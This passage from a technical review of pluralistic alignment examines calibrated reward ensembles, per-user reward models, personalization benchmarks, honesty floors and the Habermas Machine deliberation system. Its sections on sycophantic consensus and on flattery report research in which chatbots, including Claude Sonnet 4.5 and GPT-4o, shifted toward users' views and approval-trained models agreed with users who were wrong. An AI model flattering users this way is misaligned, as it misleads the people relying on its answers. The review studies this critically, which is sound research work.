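The target looks odd because $e$ can be negative and $\sigma$ can't. It also changes sign when the two responses swap places. But if the data list each pair in random order, the two orderings average to a target of $\tfrac{1}{2} + e$, so the new model favors whichever response the ensemble underrates.

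In the three-response example, 75% of people prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 75% prefer X to Z, so the first model ranks the responses X, Y, Z. The ensemble then predicts 100% on each pair, which leaves an error of −0.25. The second model therefore has a target of 0.25 and ranks the responses in reverse. Refitting the weights gives the first model 0.75 and the second 0.25, and the ensemble matches the population.

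Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. In the table, the average majority is the share of annotators who chose the more popular response, averaged over pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who judged | Judges per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
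| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | People | 7.56 | 84% |

(Four people answering at random would produce an average majority of 69%, so the figure for MultiPref probably reflects how the researchers counted ties as well as real disagreement.)

They compared each ensemble with the best possible single reward function, which always ranks the majority's choice higher. In effect, this function predicts that 100% of people prefer the more popular response, so its squared error is 0.25 on an even split and 0.0625 on a three-to-one split. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than this function on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

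This is a low bar. Take any reward function and its exact reverse, and give them equal weight. The resulting ensemble predicts a 50–50 split on every pair and has learned nothing, but it still beats the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, because

$$\big(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 - (1 - P)^2 = P - \tfrac{3}{4}$$

where $P$ is the majority's share. By the averages in the table, that covers MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results for PersonalLLM and Reddit are more informative, but one of those datasets contains no human judgments and the other is small. The researchers also didn't compare the ensembles with the percentages that one ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts, which would have been a harder test.

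The observed shares are noisy too. If a population is evenly divided and four people judge a pair, their share typically differs from the population's by 25 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error. Developers can therefore still use the measured error to compare ensembles, but not to tell how close any of them is to perfect calibration.

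As a test of whether the eight models differed, each one ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed noticeably, though least for the Reddit ensemble. But the examples suggest that much of the variety is in style. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top choices of the first five models were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in length, tone and emphasis. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that length and formatting explain much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An ensemble can match the annotators' split closely without containing the moral or political views that the word "pluralism" suggests.

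### Who counts as an outlier

A calibrated ensemble could include a reward function that most people would find appalling. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each function a disagreement score $\Phi$, the chance that it disagrees with a random person about a random pair. If $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score that any reward function could have, a function is an outlier when

$$\Phi > \beta\,\Phi_{\min} + (\beta + 1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

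where the developer chooses $\beta$, which must be at least 2. They prove that outliers can hold at most $1/(\beta - 1)$ of an ensemble's weight, and that developers can remove them while keeping the calibration error below $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$.

The removal procedure is blunter than the definition. It deletes the functions that disagree most with the rest of the ensemble, up to a total weight of $1/(\beta-1)$, whether or not they are outliers. In the three-response example, the majority's function has a disagreement score of 0.25 and the minority's has 0.75. With $\beta = 5$ and perfect calibration, a function would need a score above 1.25 to be an outlier, which is impossible for a probability. But the procedure may remove up to a quarter of the weight, and the minority holds exactly a quarter. It deletes the minority, and the pruned ensemble predicts that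 everyone prefers X. Its calibration error of 0.0625 is exactly what the theorem permits. (A more careful procedure would delete only functions above the threshold, and the minority would survive.)

The guarantee is also weak for divided populations. In HelpSteer2, even the best single function disagrees with a random annotator at least 26% of the time. At that rate, nothing can count as an outlier if $\beta$ is 4 or more, and for any smaller $\beta$ the theorem allows developers to delete more than a third of the ensemble.

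More fundamentally, the score measures how unusual a function is, and unusual preferences aren't necessarily harmful. Because the score is an average over all prompts, a function that is conventional about everything except instructions for making weapons would score low and be kept, while one that reflects harmless but unfashionable tastes in writing could score high and be removed. A developer who wants to exclude dangerous views has to specify them. Pruning by disagreement instead leaves the most unusual people in the population without a policy.

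### Different populations with the same shares

Even perfect calibration doesn't recover the population's rankings. Suppose half the people in one population rank X first, Y second and Z third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second population, half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but everyone's second choice, and so the natural compromise, is Y in the first and X in the second.

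The running example has the same problem. Its 75% shares would also arise if half the population ranked the responses X, Y, Z; a quarter ranked them Y, X, Z; and a quarter ranked them Z, X, Y. Nobody in that population ranks X last, but a quarter of the original population does.

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for any calibrated ensemble rather than trying to recover the true one. They also note that an ensemble can match how people split on every pair of responses without matching their favorites among three or more. The true population and the alternative agree on every pair, but X is the favorite of 75% of people in one and 50% in the other. When several ensembles fit equally well, details of the training procedure determine which one developers get.

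A second answer from the same person can remove the ambiguity. If each person chooses between X and Y and then between Y and Z, nobody in the first of the two evenly split populations picks Y both times, but half the people in the second do. Developers only need to know that the two answers came from the same person, not who that person is.

Pairs of answers like these determine the share of people with each ranking when there are three responses, but not when there are four. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, so describing a population takes 23 independent numbers, but the answers to single questions and pairs of questions supply at most 21.

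In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show that two comparisons per person are enough for any number of responses if preferences have a simple structure. They describe each response by a list of $d$ numbers and each person by a vector $\theta$ of $d$ weights, and assume that a person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its numbers. They also assume that every $\theta$ has length 1, and that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction. Each comparison then tests whether $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$ for a direction $q$ that the developers choose.

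If we pick $q$ at random, keep it when the answer is yes and replace it with zero when the answer is no, the average over many questions is $c\,\theta$, where $c$ is a known constant. Everything perpendicular to $\theta$ cancels out by symmetry. If the same person answers two independent questions $q$ and $q'$, we can do the same with the product $q q'^{\top}$, keeping it only when both answers are yes. Its average is $c^2\,\theta\theta^{\top}$, so averaging over people gives

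$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^{\top}\big] = \frac{1}{c^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,q'}\big[Q(q,q')\; q q'^{\top}\big]$$

where $Q(q,q')$ is the share of people who answer yes to both. This matrix, together with the average $\theta$, determines how much people's utilities vary for any response. Single answers can't do this. If half the population has the vector $\theta$ and the other half $-\theta$, every question splits 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is. Ge and colleagues go on to prove that two answers per person determine the entire distribution of $\theta$.

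Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average reward, because here every $\theta$ is assumed to have length 1, which fixes in advance how strongly each person feels overall. The assumption about directions is also demanding, because a language model may be unable to write two sensible responses that differ only in some arbitrary combination of features. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite data, the number of people needed to estimate the matrix grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and recovering finer details of the distribution takes more.

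Each function in a calibrated ensemble always gives the same answer to the same question, so the ensemble represents any 50–50 split as two groups with firm preferences, even if people answered at random or had no preference but had to pick one. Asking the same person the same question twice helps to distinguish lasting disagreement from noise.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two people disagree with how often one person gives a different answer when asked again. If people split into two equal, firm camps, the rates are 50% and 0%. If they answer at random, both rates are 50%. The gap between the rates is half of the lasting disagreement, which they define as the variance in people's average answers, with answers coded as +1 and −1. Distinguishing random answers from a lack of preference requires a "no preference" option. They tested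 these estimates only on synthetic data that fit their assumptions. Real people may remember and repeat their first answer, which would make disagreement look firmer than it is.

### Three ways to use the ensemble

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, separates how a system represents people's preferences from what it should do when they disagree. It treats whose preferences count as a further choice. Pairwise calibration concerns only representation. Halpern and colleagues offer three options for handling disagreement, based on the forms of pluralism that Taylor Sorensen and others described in 2024. All three start with training a separate policy for each reward function.

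- **Show several answers or merge them.** This corresponds to Overton pluralism, which aims to cover the range of views that people hold on an issue.
- **Pick the policy that fits the user.** This corresponds to steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully adopts a specified perspective.
- **Sample a policy according to its weight.** This corresponds to distributional pluralism, in which the model's answers are as common as they are in the population.

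The table applies these options to the two ensembles that fit a 50–50 split on every pair, assuming each policy returns its highest-scoring response.

| | Ensemble ranks X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X | Ensemble ranks Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers | X and Z | Y and Z |
| One merged answer, if it is everyone's second choice | Y | X |
| Policy for a user whose favorite is X | Returns X | Doesn't exist |
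| Sampling by weight | X or Z, equally often | Y or Z, equally often |

Comparison data can't show which column is right, yet every row depends on it.

When a system shows several answers, a view with 5% of the weight gets as much space as one with 60% unless someone decides to use the weights. Developers also influence which views appear by choosing the number of models and pruning outliers. Wu and Bodhwani hold that a claim to Overton pluralism requires evidence that people support the views shown. Calibration doesn't provide that evidence, because a function in the ensemble needn't match any real person. Merging the answers into a consensus statement gives everyone the same output, and whoever designs the merging step decides how to combine them.

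Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing the policy whose "persona or metadata" best fits what the user has declared. Training without annotator identities produces no such description, so someone has to study the policies, describe them and decide which users each one suits. Matching policies to users therefore doesn't fully avoid aggregation. Users could choose for themselves after seeing samples, but only from the policies that the developers kept.

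Sampling by weight is itself an aggregation rule. If the ensemble contains the population's real rankings, sampling amounts to random dictatorship. This preserves variety across the population, but because the draw ignores who is asking, only 62.5% of users in the running example get their favorite response, compared with 75% if everyone gets X. That tradeoff may be good for story ideas or generated images, the kind of use Halpern and colleagues recommend, and poor for medical advice.

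The ensemble's answers may also not match people's frequencies, because the drift penalty keeps a policy from always returning its highest-reward answer. Halpern and colleagues calibrate the reward functions rather than the policies because that is easier, and acknowledge that the policies' answers match the shares only when the penalty is weak. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which matching the overall frequencies exactly hides large errors. Two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that reverses these figures still produces A half the time overall, so it matches the whole population while misrepresenting both groups.

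Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to the goal of matching frequencies itself. If a chatbot agrees with each user, its answers across all conversations will mirror the population's opinions, but no user will encounter a view other than their own. They argue that pluralism requires disagreement to stay visible within a conversation, and that a chatbot should change its position in response to reasons, not pressure.

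Their evidence is a small test of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about contested values. Both tended to move toward the user's view and scored poorly on revising their positions for good reasons. The test doesn't involve calibrated ensembles, but the argument applies to them. Sampling gives each user one answer with no sign that another draw would have gone differently, and matching by declared preference shows people what they already favor. Displaying several answers does better, and so would telling the user that about a quarter of people prefer a different response, a share that a calibrated ensemble can estimate. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that someone also has to set the standard they propose, because people can disagree about which reasons for changing one's mind are good.

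## A reward for each user

A calibrated ensemble can estimate that a quarter of people would prefer a different response, but not whether the person asking is one of them. A per-user reward model, whose scores depend on who is asking, is meant to predict this from a few of that person's choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. A system with no information about who is asking can satisfy at most 51% of users, while one that had each user's preference could satisfy them all.

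Training a separate reward model for every user isn't practical because it would typically take thousands of choices from each person (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*). Researchers therefore learn most of the model from everyone's choices and only a few numbers from each user's own choices.

### Shared features and personal weights

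The most common design does for individual users what the shared layer of Mukherjee and colleagues did for groups. The reward of response $y$ for user $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$r_i(y) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(y)$$

Here $\phi_k(y)$ is the response's score on feature $k$, and $w_{i,k}$ is how much user $i$ values that feature. The developers train one neural network to compute the features and fit the existing users' weights at the same time, using the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons that record who made each choice. For a new user, the developers freeze the network and estimate only that person's weights. Three groups published versions of this design in March and April 2025: Barreto and colleagues; Shenfeld and colleagues; and Bose, Xiong and colleagues, in *LoRe*.

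In the three-response example, suppose the network has learned two features that match the two groups' rewards. The majority feature gives X, Y and Z scores of 7, 6 and 5, and the minority feature gives them 0, 6 and 10. A user who puts all the weight on the majority feature gets X, and one who puts it all on the minority feature gets Z. A user with weights of 0.83 and 0.17 values X at 5.81, Y at 6 and Z at 5.85, so gets Y, which was nobody's favorite in the original population. A method that sorted annotators into two groups would have to place this user in one of them.

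*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier, less restrictive method, variational preference learning (VPL). VPL describes each user with a hidden vector, which the reward network takes as an input alongside the response. The reward can therefore depend on the user in ways that a weighted sum can't express. In the paper's illustration, some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones, and VPL has to infer which kind of user is asking.

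### Estimating a new user's preferences

With only a few choices to go on, the estimate depends heavily on what the method assumes about a new user. Let $d$ be the predicted reward advantage of a detailed answer over a brief one. Suppose that earlier users mostly liked detail, so the model starts with a prior for $d$, a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. If a new user picks the brief answer $n$ times in a row, the most probable $d$ is the one that maximizes

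$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(d - 1)^2 + n \log \sigma(-d)$$

The left-hand term pulls $d$ toward the population's average, and the other pulls it toward the user's choices. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d = 1 - n\,\sigma(d)$, which we can solve numerically.

| Brief answers chosen in a row | Most probable $d$ | Predicted chance of choosing brief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.00 | 50% |
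| 3 | −0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | −0.68 | 66% |
| 10 | −1.24 | 78% |

The prediction follows the population's preference until the user's brief choices outnumber the detailed ones by three. This can take a while, because a person whose true $d$ is −1 picks the brief answer only 73% of the time and has a 39% chance of picking it the first three times.

The variance of the prior matters as much as its mean. With a variance of 4, a single brief choice makes $d$ negative, while with a variance of 0.25 it takes nine. A tight prior keeps the model from overreacting to one careless click, but users with unusual tastes then wait longest for a model that fits them.

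VPL has a prior of this kind, though it applies to the whole hidden vector. A second network, the encoder, takes a user's choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the vectors that could describe them. During training, a KL penalty keeps this distribution close to the prior unless the choices are evidence for a different one. For a new user, the encoder runs once on their choices, with no further fitting.

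Barreto and colleagues fit a new user's weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The fit has no misleading local optima, but plain logistic regression has no prior. If one weight determined $d$, a single choice of the brief answer would push $d$ toward minus infinity, because there would be no prior to limit it. The method therefore needs a varied set of choices, and about 30 were enough in their experiments.

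Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to a normal prior centered on zero. In the one-weight example, a penalty that matches a variance of 1 would start $d$ at 0 and move it to −0.40 after the user chooses the brief response once, whatever earlier users preferred. They also select each question using the user's previous answers. The system finds the combination of features for which the user's preference is most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in that combination. A user who has already shown a preference for short answers might next see a formal and an informal answer of the same length. With this method, 15 questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

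Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so every user's reward is a weighted average of a few base rewards. This keeps the estimates stable. But if every base reward favors the detailed answer, $d$ cannot become negative, however often the user chooses the brief one.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes meta reward modeling, which learns the starting weights that are then adjusted for each user. During training, the researchers treat each existing user as if they were new. They adjust the shared starting weights using 10% of the user's choices, test the result on the other 90%, and then change the starting weights and the features so that the next adjustment works better. For a real newcomer, they make one adjustment of the same kind, a gradient step whose size they set. With a starting value of 1 and a step size of 0.5, $d$ would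 be 0.63 after one brief choice, 0.27 after two and −0.10 after three. The starting weights act much like the mean of a prior, and the step size like its variance.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the impressive results come from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created users who liked or disliked each one. After ten choices from each user, their method predicted the preferences of 500 new users about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two chatbots from 2024, did no better than chance when given ten choices in their prompts. Bose and colleagues built 1,000 new users from mixtures of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse population, their method, LoRe, predicted 93.3% of preferences, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. In both experiments, however, the simulated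 users' preferences were weighted sums of shared features, which is the form the methods assume.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers without knowing that the first 15 served to estimate their weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version tailored to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The result is encouraging, especially since the features came from simulated users. But the volunteers didn't compare answers tailored to them with answers tailored to someone else, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would have liked.

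Larger tests use records of real choices. The PRISM dataset contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. In another dataset, 40 frequent annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues reported a large improvement for new users on PRISM, but Cai and colleagues later reran the same methods and did not reproduce it. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

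| Reward model | PRISM, 2025 test | PRISM, 2026 rerun | Reddit, 2025 test | Reddit, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| Meta reward modeling | – | 64.9 | – | 69.0 |

LoRe beat the single reward by ten points on PRISM in the 2025 test, but was about a point worse in the 2026 rerun. Both teams averaged their results over 20 random splits of the users, so an unlucky split probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which could have inflated LoRe's lead in 2025 or hidden it in 2026.

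Meta reward modeling beat the single reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. Its scores rose to 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit with features from a newer pretrained reward model, but most of the competing methods used the older features. PRISM gives each new user only about four choices to learn from, while the Reddit test gives 50, which may explain why personalization helped more on Reddit, though the gain was small even there. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence mixed and cites a 2025 study by Rezk and others in which models without personalization often did as well or better.

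Averages also hide large differences between users. For the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM, meta reward modeling correctly predicted 37.9% of choices, which is worse than guessing. Part of this is due to chance, because with so few test choices per person, accuracy would be low for some users even if the model served everyone equally well. Still, users can't tell whether the model represents their own preferences poorly.

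### A benchmark for personal preferences

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal fit from general quality. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Five people then rated all the answers from 1 to 5. The answers that followed the list averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for personal fit, depending on the topic, and the others averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

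The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer for 72% to 76% of users. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that current models struggle with personalization. The models in this test received only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. If the answers differed only in personal fit, and users' preferences had nothing in common, such a model should score about 50%. The higher scores suggest that many users wanted things that most people would want. The annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness than the chosen ones, at 4.30 to 4.55 compared with 4.89 to 4.97.

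Adding users' past questions to the prompt lowered the reward models' accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often passed its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely wishes. So a user's history contains useful information, but reward models trained on ordinary comparisons can't readily use it.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that score well on the benchmark lead to better-tailored answers when developers use them to select responses or train a policy. The rank correlations were 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six reward models in the comparison, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

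### When differences between users help

If everyone wants the same thing, a per-user model has more to learn and nothing to gain. Barreto and colleagues make this precise with a bound on how far performance on the training data can differ from performance on new people. The main quantity in the bound is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of annotators, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each, $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the model's loss across one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from person to person. More comparisons per person shrink only the within-person part. Suppose the two variances are 0.2 and 0.05, and the developers can afford 1,000 comparisons. With 100 comparisons from each of 10 people, the quantity is 0.0052. With one comparison from each of 1,000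 people, it is 0.00025, about a twentieth as large.

Taken alone, this bound favors asking as many people as possible one question each. But it covers only how well the training data represent the population. Developers also need to learn how one person's preferences relate to one another, and one binary choice per person can't reveal that, as Chidambaram and colleagues showed for hidden groups.

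Kang asks what kind of diversity among users is needed to learn the shared features. Suppose every existing user weights two features, clarity and warmth, equally. If the network scores a response one point too high on clarity and one too low on warmth, the errors cancel for everyone, and no amount of data from these users will reveal them. A new user who cares only about clarity then gets the wrong ranking. If half of the existing users had cared only about clarity and the other half only about warmth, their choices would have revealed both errors.

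Kang's general condition requires the average squared error in users' rewards, $\mathbb{E}_i\big[(w_i \cdot g)^2\big]$, where $g$ lists the errors in the features, to stay above zero for every error that could change which response is best for some user. In the example, $g = (1, -1)$, so the average is 0 for the uniform population and 1 for the divided one. When the condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. When it fails, the total loss grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of learners.

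The theorem assumes a fixed set of users, rewards that are weighted sums of shared features, and a clear gap between each user's best response and the next best. It doesn't directly cover new users or users who are nearly indifferent between their top two responses. But it implies that a large pool of similar annotators can be worse for this purpose than a smaller, more varied one.

### What stays the same for everyone

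Personal weights can only change how the shared features are combined. The small group from the discussion of max-min training ranks X first, Z second and Y last. With the majority and minority features above, no pair of non-negative weights produces that ranking. Z beats Y only if the weight on the majority feature is below 0.8, and X beats Z only if that weight is above 0.83. LoRe would therefore misrepresent these people no matter how many choices they made. The methods of Barreto et al. and Shenfeld et al. allow negative weights, and weights of −4.5 and −1 give the right ranking. But with thousands of possible responses and only a handful of features, some people will have preferences that no weights can reproduce.

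Developers also have partial control over what the features represent. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined reward models in which a router mixes several components depending on the prompt. With ordinary training, the router used all the components almost equally, and they behaved much alike. The researchers then added penalties that pushed the router to use few components at a time and the components to differ. The share of each component's most characteristic prompts that came from a single subject area rose from 61% to 85%, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. In another test, the researchers adapted the components to new preferences. Fifty examples raised accuracy by 25.8 points for components trained with the penalties, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary ones.

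The first test covered academic questions, professional advice, cooking and fiction, but no moral or political values. A system can therefore have distinct, readable components and still be unable to represent the disagreements people care about most.

The developers also decide how much each user's choices shape the features. Bose and colleagues average each user's loss before adding users together, so everyone counts equally. Shenfeld and colleagues add up the loss over all comparisons, so someone who made 100 choices counts ten times as much as someone who made 10. Cai and colleagues give extra weight to the half of users whose choices are hardest to predict. When they concentrated on the hardest tenth instead, overall accuracy fell and the worst-served users didn't benefit. In each case, the developers apply a rule for combining people's interests before any user has a personal weight.

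Finally, every user's responses come from the same policy. Barreto and colleagues tested their rewards by generating up to 40 responses to a prompt and returning the one with the highest personal reward. If only 1% of the policy's responses are the kind a user wants, the chance that a set of 40 includes at least one is only about one in three.

### Limits on what a user can get

Some limits on personalization are deliberate. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should let users shape a model only above a floor that applies to everyone. Under this floor, the model should aim to solve the user's actual problem competently while being accurate, honest and lawful. Language, tone, local conventions and a wide range of value tradeoffs can vary from user to user. For instance, a model could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer testimonial. Kirk, Vidgen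 and colleagues made a related proposal in 2024, that users tailor a model within bounds set by governments and the organizations that provide it.

There are two ways to build such a floor into a per-user reward. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. The weights on these features can't depend on the user's choices, or someone could end up with a negative weight on safety. Even if the weights are fixed, a strong enough personal preference can outweigh the standard. If a user's personal reward favors a false answer by 2 points and accuracy adds 1.5, the false answer still scores higher. Raising the accuracy bonus to 3 fixes this for that user, but not for one whose personal reward favors the false answer by 4.

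Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint. The system first rules out dishonest answers, then uses the reward to rank the rest. This also blocks lies told for the user's benefit, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. Maximizing good outcomes would encourage such lies, just as maximizing approval encourages flattery.

A floor of this kind is itself an aggregate target, since it settles some conflicts between preferences the same way for every user. Kazeev and Phan accept that it overrides many real preferences, and defend it by appealing to outside standards, such as forecasting scores, that don't depend on anyone's approval. This defense works best for factual accuracy. An outside standard for how much spin counts as dishonest is harder to find, and they concede that the strictness of the rule has to be a compromise with what customers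 will accept. Someone still has to set that compromise, since it can't be derived from a user's own weights.

### Flattery and narrowing

The main objection to personal rewards is that they may teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Kazeev and Phan cite earlier research in which models trained on approval learned to agree with users who were wrong. They argue that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or beliefs. A reward fitted to a whole population reduces this effect a little because opposite opinions partly offset each other, which doesn't happen with a personal reward. In the worked example, if $d$ were the advantage of a candid answer over a flattering one, a user who chose the flattering answer three times in a row would reverse the prediction.

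The usual tests wouldn't catch this, because they measure how often a reward model predicts the user's choice. A model that has correctly learned that someone likes flattery gets a higher score. But flattery doesn't require personal rewards, since Vishwarupe and colleagues found it in ordinary chatbots.

One reply is that tailoring an answer needn't make it less accurate. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, human annotators rated the tailored answers between 4.94 and 4.99 out of 5 for factual accuracy, higher than the answers that ignored the user's wishes. But most of those wishes were about what an answer should cover, and people checked the answers and had the weak ones rewritten. The ratings therefore show that an answer can be both tailored and accurate, but not what a policy would produce after training on a user's approval.

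Another reply is to learn about users from something other than their approval. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) surveyed 959 Americans with a questionnaire that measures how much a person prioritizes each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. They tested their system on 152 of the most varied profiles. For each request for advice, the system picks the two values most relevant to the question and most important to the user, and steers the answer toward them. The resulting advice matched users' profiles better than when the model was given the entire profile, and the researchers report that its logical quality stayed adequate. A person who values honesty highly could get candid advice even if they tend to click on compliments.

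However, users who prioritize values related to self-enhancement got less personalization, because those values were the hardest to steer toward. The system also prompts the model to play down relevant values that the user ranks low. Someone who cares little about tradition would get advice that gives it little weight, even when the other people in the situation care about it.

Personal rewards may narrow what people see, a worry Halpern and colleagues share. Suppose a policy initially gives detailed and brief answers equally often, and developers train it on the personal reward with $\beta = 5$. After a user has chosen brief answers three times, the policy gives them 81% of the time. After ten such choices, it gives them 99.8% of the time, so the user has almost no opportunity to show that their taste has changed.

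But an ordinary reward model also narrows the range of answers people get. With the population's $d$ of 1 and the same $\beta$, everyone gets a detailed answer 99.3% of the time, including people who have always wanted brief ones. Personal rewards make answers more varied across the population but less varied for each person. That is probably an improvement for answer length, but it is more troubling for political questions, where a shared answer at least exposes people to something they might not have chosen.

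Shenfeld and colleagues' way of choosing questions is a partial remedy, because it shows users pairs of answers that differ in ways earlier questions didn't cover. But the method is meant to reduce uncertainty, so there is less reason to show alternatives once the estimate of a user's preferences is confident. Developers who want people to keep seeing other views would have to reserve some answers for that purpose and decide how often to show users answers that rank lower under their own reward.

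## Personal rewards and a vote on a group statement

A per-user reward model can give different people different answers, but a citizens' assembly that issues a recommendation has to agree on a single text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to use personal rewards to write statements that people with different political views would all endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

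### From opinions to one text

Groups of about five people spend 15 minutes on a question, such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The researchers had fine-tuned it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A personalized reward model scores how much each participant would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking for each person.
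4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated vote to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. The participants privately criticize the chosen statement. The system uses their critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

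At the end, they say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The reward model, unlike those in the previous section, needs no earlier choices from a new participant. It is a single Bradley–Terry model that takes the person's written opinion as an input, so it has to use a paragraph averaging 65 words to predict how its author would rank 16 statements.

### A vote among three statements

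Suppose the reward model gives these scores to three statements about the voting age.

| | A: 16 for all elections | B: 16 for local elections only | C: keep it at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Cal | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 4.67 | 5.33 | 4.00 |
| Lowest | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The Schulze method uses only the order of each person's scores. Ana and Ben both rank A first, so A beats each of B and C by two votes to one. If a statement beats every other one head to head, the method always picks it, so A wins.

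Sometimes no such statement exists. Suppose that in a group of seven, five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. The Schulze method then looks at chains of majorities and measures each chain by its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, which outweighs C's direct majority of 4 over A. A also ranks above B, because the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 4. A therefore wins. (With three participants, every majority in a cycle is two to one, so the result is a tie.)

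In the first example, some other reasonable rules pick B, which all three participants find acceptable. These include the average rule, the max-min rule, and a rule that uses only rankings and picks the statement that the fewest participants rank last. Borda count picks A, as Schulze does.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which very similar statements don't split the vote, since a language model asked for 16 drafts may write several nearly identical ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that rankings avoid weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's, and may give participants less reason to exaggerate. But with rankings, Cal's strong objection to A counts no more than Ben's mild preference for it.

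### The forerunner and its welfare functions

An earlier version of the system did weigh strengths. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also generated 16 drafts and predicted each participant's agreement, but they combined the predictions with a welfare function:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{p} + u_2^{p} + \dots + u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 - \alpha$$

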